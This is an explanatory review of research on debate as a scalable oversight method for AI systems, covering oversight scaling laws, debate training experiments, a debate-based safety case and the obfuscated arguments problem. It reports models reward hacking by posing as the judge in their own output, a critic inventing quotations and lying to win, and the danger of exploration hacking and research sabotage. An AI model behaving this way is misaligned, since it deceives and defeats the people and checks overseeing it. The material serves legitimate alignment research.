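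The AI judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues had no hidden text to learn about either. When the researchers did not tell the judges what to believe beforehand, only GPT-5.2 gained significantly from debate. Gemini 3 Flash went from 93 to 96 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near 92, GPT-4o went from 86 to 85 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, but none of these changes was statistically significant. All three small open models lost accuracy, though only Gemma-3-4B did so significantly. Judging by public benchmarks, these small models were also the AI judges furthest behind the debaters. When the researchers instructed the stronger judges to start from a true or a false general belief, debate significantly helped GPT-4o (from 54 to 61 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50 to 60), but not GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.

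Majority voting, one of the remedies proposed in 2018, did little for AI judges. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with opposing beliefs, deciding by majority vote, went from 50.5 percent accuracy before the debate to 53.8 percent after it, which was not a significant gain. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent during the discussion, mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer.

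### A formula for the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. They borrow the Elo rating from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. The overseer's chance of success is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O) ÷ 400))

where S is the system's rating at this particular game and O is the overseer's. The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then asked how these ratings change with general ability, which they measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their model, a player's skill at the game stays flat until it has the minimum ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more ability no longer helps.

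Suppose that an oversight game favors the overseer by 200 points when both players have the same general ability, and that each player gains one point of skill for every point of general ability. With a general gap of 400 points, the system is 200 points ahead at the game (400 − 200), so the overseer succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or 24 percent. Other gaps give these results:

| Gap in general ability | System's lead at the game | Overseer's chance of success |
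|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | 76% |
| 200 | 0 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 24% |
| 600 | 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 600 | 3% |

Working in steps can improve the chance of success. The overseer checks a system slightly stronger than itself, and that system, once trusted, checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In this example, two steps of 300 points have a 13 percent chance (0.36 × 0.36) of bridging a 600-point gap, compared with 9 percent for a single step. Engels and colleagues found that such chains help much more in games that favor the overseer more strongly.

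They then estimated the slopes for four real games and calculated the best chain for a gap of 400 points. The overseer's success rate was 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent at finding backdoors hidden in computer code, 9.4 percent in a simulated AI escape and 51.7 percent in debate. Random play almost never wins the first three games, but a debate judge who flips a coin would be right half the time, so debate's advantage over guessing was less than two percentage points. These estimates are extrapolations, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

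In debates on one set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The same model argued both sides, so extra skill helped the liar as much as the honest debater. Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests that a specialized overseer could remain effective against very persuasive systems. But it also means that stronger debaters did not make the judge more accurate, as they would have to for oversight to improve along with the systems it supervises. The evidence is thin, since it covers only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and the judge's rating was also mostly flat on one of them.

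### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) investigated when a weaker judge benefits from debate. One copy of a strong model wrote and defended a solution, and a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which saw everything the debaters saw, then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. In the baseline, the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

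The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. They also read sampled transcripts to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself (no critic → critic) |
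|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

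Two conditions separated the three pairings that gained from the two that did not. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the two pairings that did not gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said.

The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater does not predict whether the judge gains from debate. The larger Qwen judge was 8.5 percentage points behind its debater and gained a lot, while the gpt-oss judge was 8.7 points behind and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash gained despite a gap of 50 points.

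In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by stopping judges from approving bad solutions, which lowered the rate of wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points. If developers train a model on such verdicts, a wrongful approval teaches it that the flaw is acceptable. Almost the entire gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues had also found no difference between one round and three.

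The largest Qwen gain shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Elasky and colleagues also point out that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that the puzzles were much harder than the code, which makes it difficult to separate their two conditions from general ability.

The study may not have tested debate as Irving and colleagues meant it, because the critic was free to agree and nobody had to defend a position they thought was wrong. In the comments on a post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader wrote that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the team agreed that it was not adversarial. This weakens the result as evidence for debate, because an opponent who is mistaken is easier to handle than one who is trying to mislead the judge.

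### Cooperation instead of debate

If the adversarial part of debate contributes little, two AI systems might help a weak judge more by trying to agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this against ordinary debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In their method, two models that gave different answers look for the "crux", the step on which they disagree. In each round, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, the judge reads the exchange and decides.

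Jiang and colleagues took questions from three expert-level exams and kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Source of the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two separate cases | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
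| The more accurate of the two strong models, without a judge | 64.6% |

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 19.6 to 49.2 percent, but one of the two answers was always correct, so picking at random would have been right half the time. The debates therefore helped these judges only by narrowing their options to two. Reading two separate cases helped more, which suggests that the rebuttals did harm. The result does not count fully against the 2018 proposal, because Irving and colleagues had asked for matched debaters and these were different models of unequal accuracy.

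Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge for one of the two pairs of strong models. Cooperation was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger tiers. As with Gemma 7B and the other small models, judges near the bottom of the range could not make use of an argument between experts.

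Cooperation largely avoids the problem by taking the decision away from the judge. The two models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues checked, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer more than 99 percent of the time. If both models agree on a wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly approve it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest model would defeat both methods. Cooperation may therefore suit systems that are honest but fallible, whereas debate was supposed to work without assuming honesty.

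Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) focus on free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Whether anyone named a gap that is too wide

None of these proponents named a capability gap at which people should stop relying on debate. Irving and colleagues required matched debaters and a judge above some threshold, but gave no number for either. Kenton and colleagues said what strong success would look like, and when they did not find it, they recommended further experiments. Jiang and colleagues, who favor an alternative, prove that cooperation does at least as well as debate when the judge's ability is below some level and the models' confidence matches their accuracy, but their theorem does not give that level.

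The formula from Engels and colleagues would allow someone to set a limit by choosing the success rate that oversight must reach. They cite such standards in other fields, including a US limit of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft, but they chose none for AI. Even a 99 percent chance of success in one step requires the overseer to be about 800 points ahead at the game. In the example above, where the game favors the overseer by 200 points, the overseer would need to be 600 points more capable than the system it supervises, whereas scalable oversight is meant for systems more capable than their overseers.

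Researchers measure the gap between judge and debaters in different ways, such as leaderboard ratings, benchmark positions and the share of problems each model solves alone. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing experiments, particularly those on debate, do not generalize to other oversight methods, and propose a common benchmark.

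Elasky and colleagues come closest to a stopping rule. Before using debate to label answers, they recommend checking whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. If either check fails, their results suggest that debate will add nothing. They derived these conditions from the same five pairings that the conditions explain, so the rule still needs a test on new pairings. Scoring the critic and the judge also requires tasks with known answers. They hope that debate will help with research ideas and experimental designs, where correctness is hard to check, but they have not tested it there.

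## Debate: whether training with it stays stable, honest and competitive

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but in most of the experiments described so far, it only helped a judge evaluate models that were already trained. Training adds difficulties because the debaters keep changing in whatever way wins more verdicts. Irving and colleagues described five ways this could go wrong and gave a measurable sign for only one.

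### The training worries of 2018

Debate might produce weaker models than other training methods, because a model may need extra capacity to defend an answer, beyond what it needs to find it. Developers would then have a reason to use another method even if debate were safer. Irving and colleagues replied that other methods also train helper networks that developers later discard, so the burden may not be special to debate. They also argued that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think anyway, and that people may not want to use a stronger model if nobody can explain its answers. They conceded that human judges are slow, and that a rival could train its system much faster in a simulated environment that has little to do with human goals.

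The argument that debate rewards honesty assumes optimal play, which no real system reaches. Irving and colleagues hoped that agents near optimal play would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not misleading the judge on purpose. They admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". Much depends on the judge's instructions, especially on whether the judge gives more credit for a better argument or for exposing a flaw.

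Training might also go in circles. Both agents first learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither of them lies, they forget how to expose lies. One agent then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by having agents play against older versions of themselves. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, trained this way and later versions did not, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains when self-play becomes stable.

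Proponents worried that debates may never settle, and the measurable sign they gave is that even the last statement still switches the judge to the other side.

Training a superhuman AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues shared this concern but found that the obvious remedy, rewarding both agents for being honest together, would make things worse. Developers would need a definition of honesty that they do not have, and the agents could agree on a consistent set of lies. They added that other training methods have the same problem, since ordinary reinforcement learning agents already learn to fool their reward functions.

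### Picking the most persuasive arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, imitated the effect of training without any training. One model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. Debaters usually become more persuasive when there are more versions to choose from. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of different strength in this and similar ways, and had them argue about the same kind of science fiction stories that Michael and colleagues had used, which the judge could not read.

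The more persuasive the debaters were, the more often the judge found the right answer. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than the debater with the wrong one. The trend also held for judges whose preferences were not used to select the arguments. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness gave the biggest advantage to consultants arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge became less accurate.

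| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These results are only weak evidence against the worry that persuasion and deception go together. Picking the best of 16 or 32 arguments can't produce a tactic the model would never have tried, whereas training can gradually reinforce one. The models had also already gone through RLHF, which made them inclined to be honest, and Khan and colleagues did not know whether debate would work with deceptive models. Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations from the stories, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. This suggests that the verifiable quotations accounted for much of the judges' accuracy. The debaters' own arguments helped the dishonest debater, and training would make those arguments more persuasive.

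Khan and colleagues also varied the length of the debates, up to six rounds. The AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, which suggests that the liar becomes more convincing as the debate goes on. Irving and colleagues had described a check that follows a judge's opinion through one debate, whereas this experiment compared debates of different lengths. It still gives some support to the worry that further statements do harm when the judge is weak.

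### Training a small model by self-play

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic had trained models to debate in 2023 and found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, at New York University, reported the first gain a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the same kind of questions about stories and trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, as follows:

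1. The model first learned the format from transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4.
2. It then debated a copy of itself. Whenever it was the turn of the side in training, the model wrote two speeches instead of one, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. A judge read each finished debate and stated how confident it was in each side. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side across the debates that contained it.
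4. Training made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward.

The fully trained model won 67 percent of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31 percent for the model at the end of step 1. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶), although neither the judge nor the debaters received any correct answers during self-play. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way, the judge did not become more accurate.

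The debaters and consultants also learned to quote differently. During training, the debaters came to quote 96 percent more words from the story. The consultants quoted less, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Its rankings correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned what convinced one particular judge, while the debaters had learned something more general. This is the study's best evidence against the worry about deception.

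The study is weaker evidence for the mechanism that debate relies on. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77 percent of the time with debate, 75 percent with double consultancy, in which it read a separate case for each answer, and 68 percent with ordinary consultancy. Single-round debates, in which nobody can reply, were just as useful as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation did not yet seem to play a role in the judge's decisions. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents forget how to expose lies, since these agents had hardly learned to do it in a way that affected those decisions.

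The judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model than the debaters. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read the story. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledged that stronger models might find strategies that confuse a judge.

### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) came much closer to the original proposal. It concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward in place of people. A model trained this way tends to learn reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

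The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, one player (Alice) writes a solution and the other (Bob) criticizes it. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favor Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model plays both parts and learns from both. The baseline omits Bob. A third version omits the judge and rewards Alice for matching the known correct answer, which shows how well the model can do with perfect supervision.

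| What the model's reward came from | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge, after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers. Both versions with a judge produced a model that outperformed the judge, which could solve only 67 percent of the problems itself.

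Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important than the two-point gain because developers can't tell when accuracy peaks on tasks without known answers. Developers therefore need a method that does no harm if they train for too long. In the baseline, Alice began inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. These appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not pick up these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's accuracy also held roughly steady for much longer.

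Two other changes to the baseline did not help. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly. So the benefit of debate did not come simply from giving the judge more to compare or text that was easier to check.

### What the critic learned

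Bob did not become honest during training: he often conceded that Alice was right at first, but rarely did by the end. The team had given him an "Honest Broker" prompt that instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode it, and he ended up behaving just as he did when prompted to attack. Some of his criticisms identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

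Bob was this restrained only because the team limited his criticism to between 50 and 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms, exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Khan and colleagues had already capped the length of arguments for a similar reason. Kenton and colleagues report that another team, which trained debaters on easier mathematics problems in 2026, also saw Alice's counterpart improve while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

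The drawback of the limit is that Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The team also found this fix by trial and error, after seeing the failure. A more capable critic might find ways to mislead a judge in 50 words, and the experiment provides no evidence against this.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty doesn't matter much. Developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard everything after it, so they want Bob to attack that answer as hard as he can, whatever the facts are. They write that "Bob may lie" and the protocol would still be working correctly. This differs considerably from 2018, when Irving and colleagues hoped for an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth, and saw it as an advantage of debate that nobody had to argue for a falsehood. In the 2026 version, Bob earns a reward only if he turns the judge against Alice, even if she is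 right.

One objection to this view is that Alice and Bob are the same model, so the system developers would deploy has practiced misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the habit carries over into other behavior, and they list deception as a topic for future work. The worry that training for persuasion teaches deception is therefore partly confirmed for the critic but untested for the model as a whole.

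The problem got worse when the team weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could write a rebuttal, the judge became more accurate again, and her solutions became almost as accurate as they were after training with one criticism and the normal judge. But she also used capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals.

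In another test, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode this, and her accuracy reached about the same level as without the instruction. The team calls this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

### Cycles, and the gap to verified answers

To look for the cycle that Irving and colleagues had described, the team paired Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for Bob with versions of Alice. Later versions of Alice beat the same Bob more often for roughly the first 40 percent of training, and Bob stopped improving even sooner. After that, the win rates were fairly stable and the team saw no clear cycles. The test only paired versions 5 percent of the training run apart, so it could have missed a slower cycle. Still, if Alice had gone back to wrong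 answers that Bob could no longer expose, her accuracy should have collapsed, and it did not.

To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which sets how far the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its original value, and use only half of each practice batch to improve Alice's solutions. Debate therefore took longer to reach its peak. Its accuracy leveled off 2.6 points below that of training on verified answers, and they cannot explain why.

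Whether this makes debate uncompetitive depends on the alternative. In competition mathematics, developers can check the answers and would have no reason to use debate. In writing or open-ended research they can't, so the relevant comparison is with the judge alone, and debate outperformed the judge alone. But that result comes from mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk in subjects without a definite answer.

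In another experiment, the team tried to train a truthful critic by rewarding Bob for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. They used the known answers only to set his reward, so he still had to work out whether her solution was correct. He learned slowly, but he learned well when they instead rewarded him for stating the correct verdict himself. Bob could tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

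### Whether the critic has to train at all

A cycle can arise only if both sides keep learning. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested whether both sides need to keep learning. Like Khan and colleagues, the group selected among samples instead of training. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, it generated 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution, for about $500 per problem. It could then calculate how accurate the chosen solutions would be if the solver, the critic or both became better at winning.

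Without a critic, selecting programs for their appeal to the judge made them less accurate, the same reward hacking that Kenton and colleagues saw. Adding a critic prevented this, but a critic that the group also selected for winning did no better than an ordinary one, within the margin of error. The group writes that the benefits "mostly reduce to optimizing against a fixed critique".

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs in which a fixed critic did no better than the baseline or did worse, and they call training both players essential. The disagreement may depend on how strongly the solver is trained to win. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic may help only once the solver has learned to exploit the fixed one, though it could not rule out a small benefit from training the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training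 will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, including a judge with a fixed critic. If they are right, developers can't avoid the risk of cycles by freezing the critic.

### From worries to claims

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), Irving and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute turned these worries into a list of things a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an isolated data center, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

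The argument has four main claims. The table splits the first two into the parts that need separate evidence.

| What the developer must show | Evidence that would support it | Where it stood in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game near-perfectly | A mathematical proof | Open for the protocol they had in mind |
| 1b. Training has settled | Little further improvement, and sensible-looking outputs | Obtainable for any given training run |
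| 1c. It has settled on the best strategies, not on worse ones | Guarantees that the model explored its options | No known method |
| 2a. Debate gives nearly the same answers as an examination of every possible argument | A mathematical proof | Expected from a forthcoming protocol |
| 2b. That full examination would mostly give true answers | Theory, and trial debates with human judges | Limited data, with systematic human error a major gap |
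| 2c. Small errors along the way don't change the answer | None proposed | Blank |
| 3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Continued training on debates about its work | A plan, which nobody had tested |
| 4. A few errors can't cause a disaster | Analysis of what the agent could do, and limits on its access | Argued for one type of sabotage |

Buhl and colleagues said that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques of 2025. They cited Khan's and Arnesen's results as some evidence that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have more information than the judges, but noted that this improvement had not carried over to tests with a smaller information gap. They supported the claim that training can find the best strategies in a reasonable time with a theorem about a much simpler kind of game, which they called weak evidence.

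Most of the 2018 worries appear in this list. Claim 1 covers cycles, because training that cycles never settles. Claim 2 covers imperfect play by limiting how often agents may be wrong when their play is only approximately optimal. Claim 1a covers competitiveness, since debate is useless if its players need unrealistic computing power. No claim specifically covers the swinging judge, although it was the only worry with a measurable sign.

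Buhl and colleagues also added a danger that the 2018 paper had not listed. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Training would then seem to have settled even though better play was available. The team thought this was the main way for 1c to fail, but called that judgment "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence empty. Their proposed checks include continuing to train Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly drops, she was probably not holding back.

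Claims 3 and 4 hold only where a few errors could not do great harm, because the developer needs time to notice errors and correct them through training. They fail for a system that could cause a catastrophe with a single action. Buhl and colleagues expected the most dangerous superhuman systems to be in this category, but hoped their argument would at least cover early systems that do alignment research under careful restrictions.

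In the 2026 results, Alice's accuracy leveled off at 74.7 percent, although the same model reached 77.3 percent with verified answers. Either training had stopped short of the best strategies, which would be a failure of claim 1, or the judge did not reward the extra correct answers, which would be a failure of claim 2. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, but training Bob further against a fixed Alice, as Buhl and colleagues suggested, would help show which is right.

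The sketch's example protocol was prover–estimator debate, in which one debater breaks an answer into smaller claims and the other gives each claim a probability. Its designers meant it to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose error nobody can find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou have since tried it with language models trained by reinforcement learning, on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still describe their study as one of "incentive misalignment".

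## Debate and amplification: arguments whose error nobody can find

An honest debater has to find the mistake in a false argument. The 2018 theorem behind debate assumes this ability, because its debaters can compute anything. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a series of debates between people in 2020 showed how much that matters.

### The theorem of 2018

The theorem uses the terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can answer the questions in a class called P. If an agent can show it a solution to check, it can also answer the questions in NP, such as whether a huge sudoku grid has a solution. Letting a second agent reply to the first extends the judge's reach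 further, as does each additional exchange. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is 6, but Alice says 7.

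1. Alice has to say how her 7 primes divide between the two halves of the range. She says 4 below 8, which is right, and 3 from 8 to 15, which is one too many.
2. Bob points to the upper half. Alice divides her 3 into 1 from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15.
3. Bob points to the range from 12 to 15. Alice claims one prime among 12 and 13, and one among 14 and 15.
4. Bob points to the last pair. Alice has to name a prime and says 15.
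5. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only adds small numbers and tests a single number at the end. Doubling the range adds one step, so 20 steps cover about a million numbers, and 100 steps cover a range too large for any computer to go through. Alice does best by giving the true count at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

To find the lie, however, Bob needs the right count for every range. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers with n binary digits, which is about 10^15 steps for n = 100 and about 10^30 for n = 200. Bob can do this in the theorem because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, but the theorem led them to hope that only the strength of the models, not the quality of the supervision, would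 limit debate.

### Physics debates between people

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, and Elizabeth Barnes tried the game with human debaters and judges, and described the results in *Debate update* (2020). The debates were about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Online workers made poor judges at first, partly because they were inattentive. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be too hard for them.

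Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them:

| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Made true claims that were misleading when taken together | The opponent may move the debate to the question of which answer the claims support |
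| Made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning was convenient | The opponent may question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, that does not know how the debate went on |
| Asked the same question again and again | A debater who wants to choose the next topic pays with part of their score |
| Overstated how certain a claim was | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins |

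The last change addresses a problem with rewarding confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The rule about copies also needed a substitute, since people can't be copied, so a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the questions.

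Barnes and Christiano had no solution to one remaining problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano noted that Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years earlier, since optimal play can require more computation than any debater has. Their new observation was that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation, and that it looked much like honest play.

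### Why the judge cannot tell the two cases apart

Barnes and Christiano explain the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number like this is not prime without finding its factors. Finding the factors is so hard that the RSA encryption system depends on it. The debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself):

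| | Honest argument: it has factors | Dishonest argument: it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A certain lemma is true | There is no prime factor below some number X |
| Step 2 | The lemma implies that the quick test is always right when it finds that a number is not prime | There is no prime factor above X |
| The opponent's reply | "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which" | "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which" |
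| What a check of a single step shows | The step is correct | The step is almost always correct |

The honest debater's reply to the dishonest argument is true, but she cannot give a stronger one. If she could always say which side of X contains a factor, she could repeat the question on ever smaller ranges. The smaller of the two factors has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about 1,024 correct answers would find it and break the encryption.

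If the honest debater says the dishonest proof contains an error but can't find it, the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof, and the judge has no way to know who is bluffing. Splitting the steps further doesn't help. If the dishonest argument has a million small steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise the judge sees 100 correct steps, as with an honest argument. A judge with enough time to check most of the steps would not need a debate, because both debaters could write out their proofs for a checker.

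Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would trouble a real debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find the factors. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and finding the flaw seemed to require checking every step.

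Two possible warning signs of an obfuscated argument can also appear in honest ones. The first is that the argument does not match how its author came to hold the belief, but an honest expert who relies on intuition also has to construct a different argument for a layperson. The second is that the argument is long and needs every step to be right, but honest arguments in physics were like that too. Two honest arguments, less than half worked out, already had about 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident of a step. If 30 independent steps are each 99 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 74 percent.

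Barnes and Christiano's evidence is qualitative, and they give no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. They thought it was less clear how useful obfuscated arguments were in free-form debates, where a liar has many other tactics.

### What is left for debaters with limited computation

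Christiano and Barnes had previously extended the PSPACE theorem by showing that, if a debater can question a copy of the opponent, debate can in theory settle every problem in the larger class NEXP. Like the PSPACE theorem, this result required debaters with unlimited computation. Nobody had expected real debaters to have that, but Christiano and Barnes had hoped that a model's clever internal concepts would let it find its way through an enormous argument and show the judge only the parts that mattered. After the physics debates, they called this hope "overly optimistic".

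Their revised claim is that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a proof of manageable length, and Arthur, who has limited time and may toss coins, checks it. If the statement is true, some proof convinces Arthur with probability above two thirds, and if it is false, every proof convinces him with probability below one third. The judge in a debate can therefore rely on an argument if it is short enough for the debaters to write out in full, or so robust that only a large number of flaws could overturn it.

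Barnes and Christiano thought the difference between these classes had caused serious trouble in their experiments. Experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something even though they could not, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence rests on concepts and a sense of which approach works, both gained from experience. A model may likewise reach an answer quickly with concepts that don't help it find the flaw in an argument built from simpler ones.

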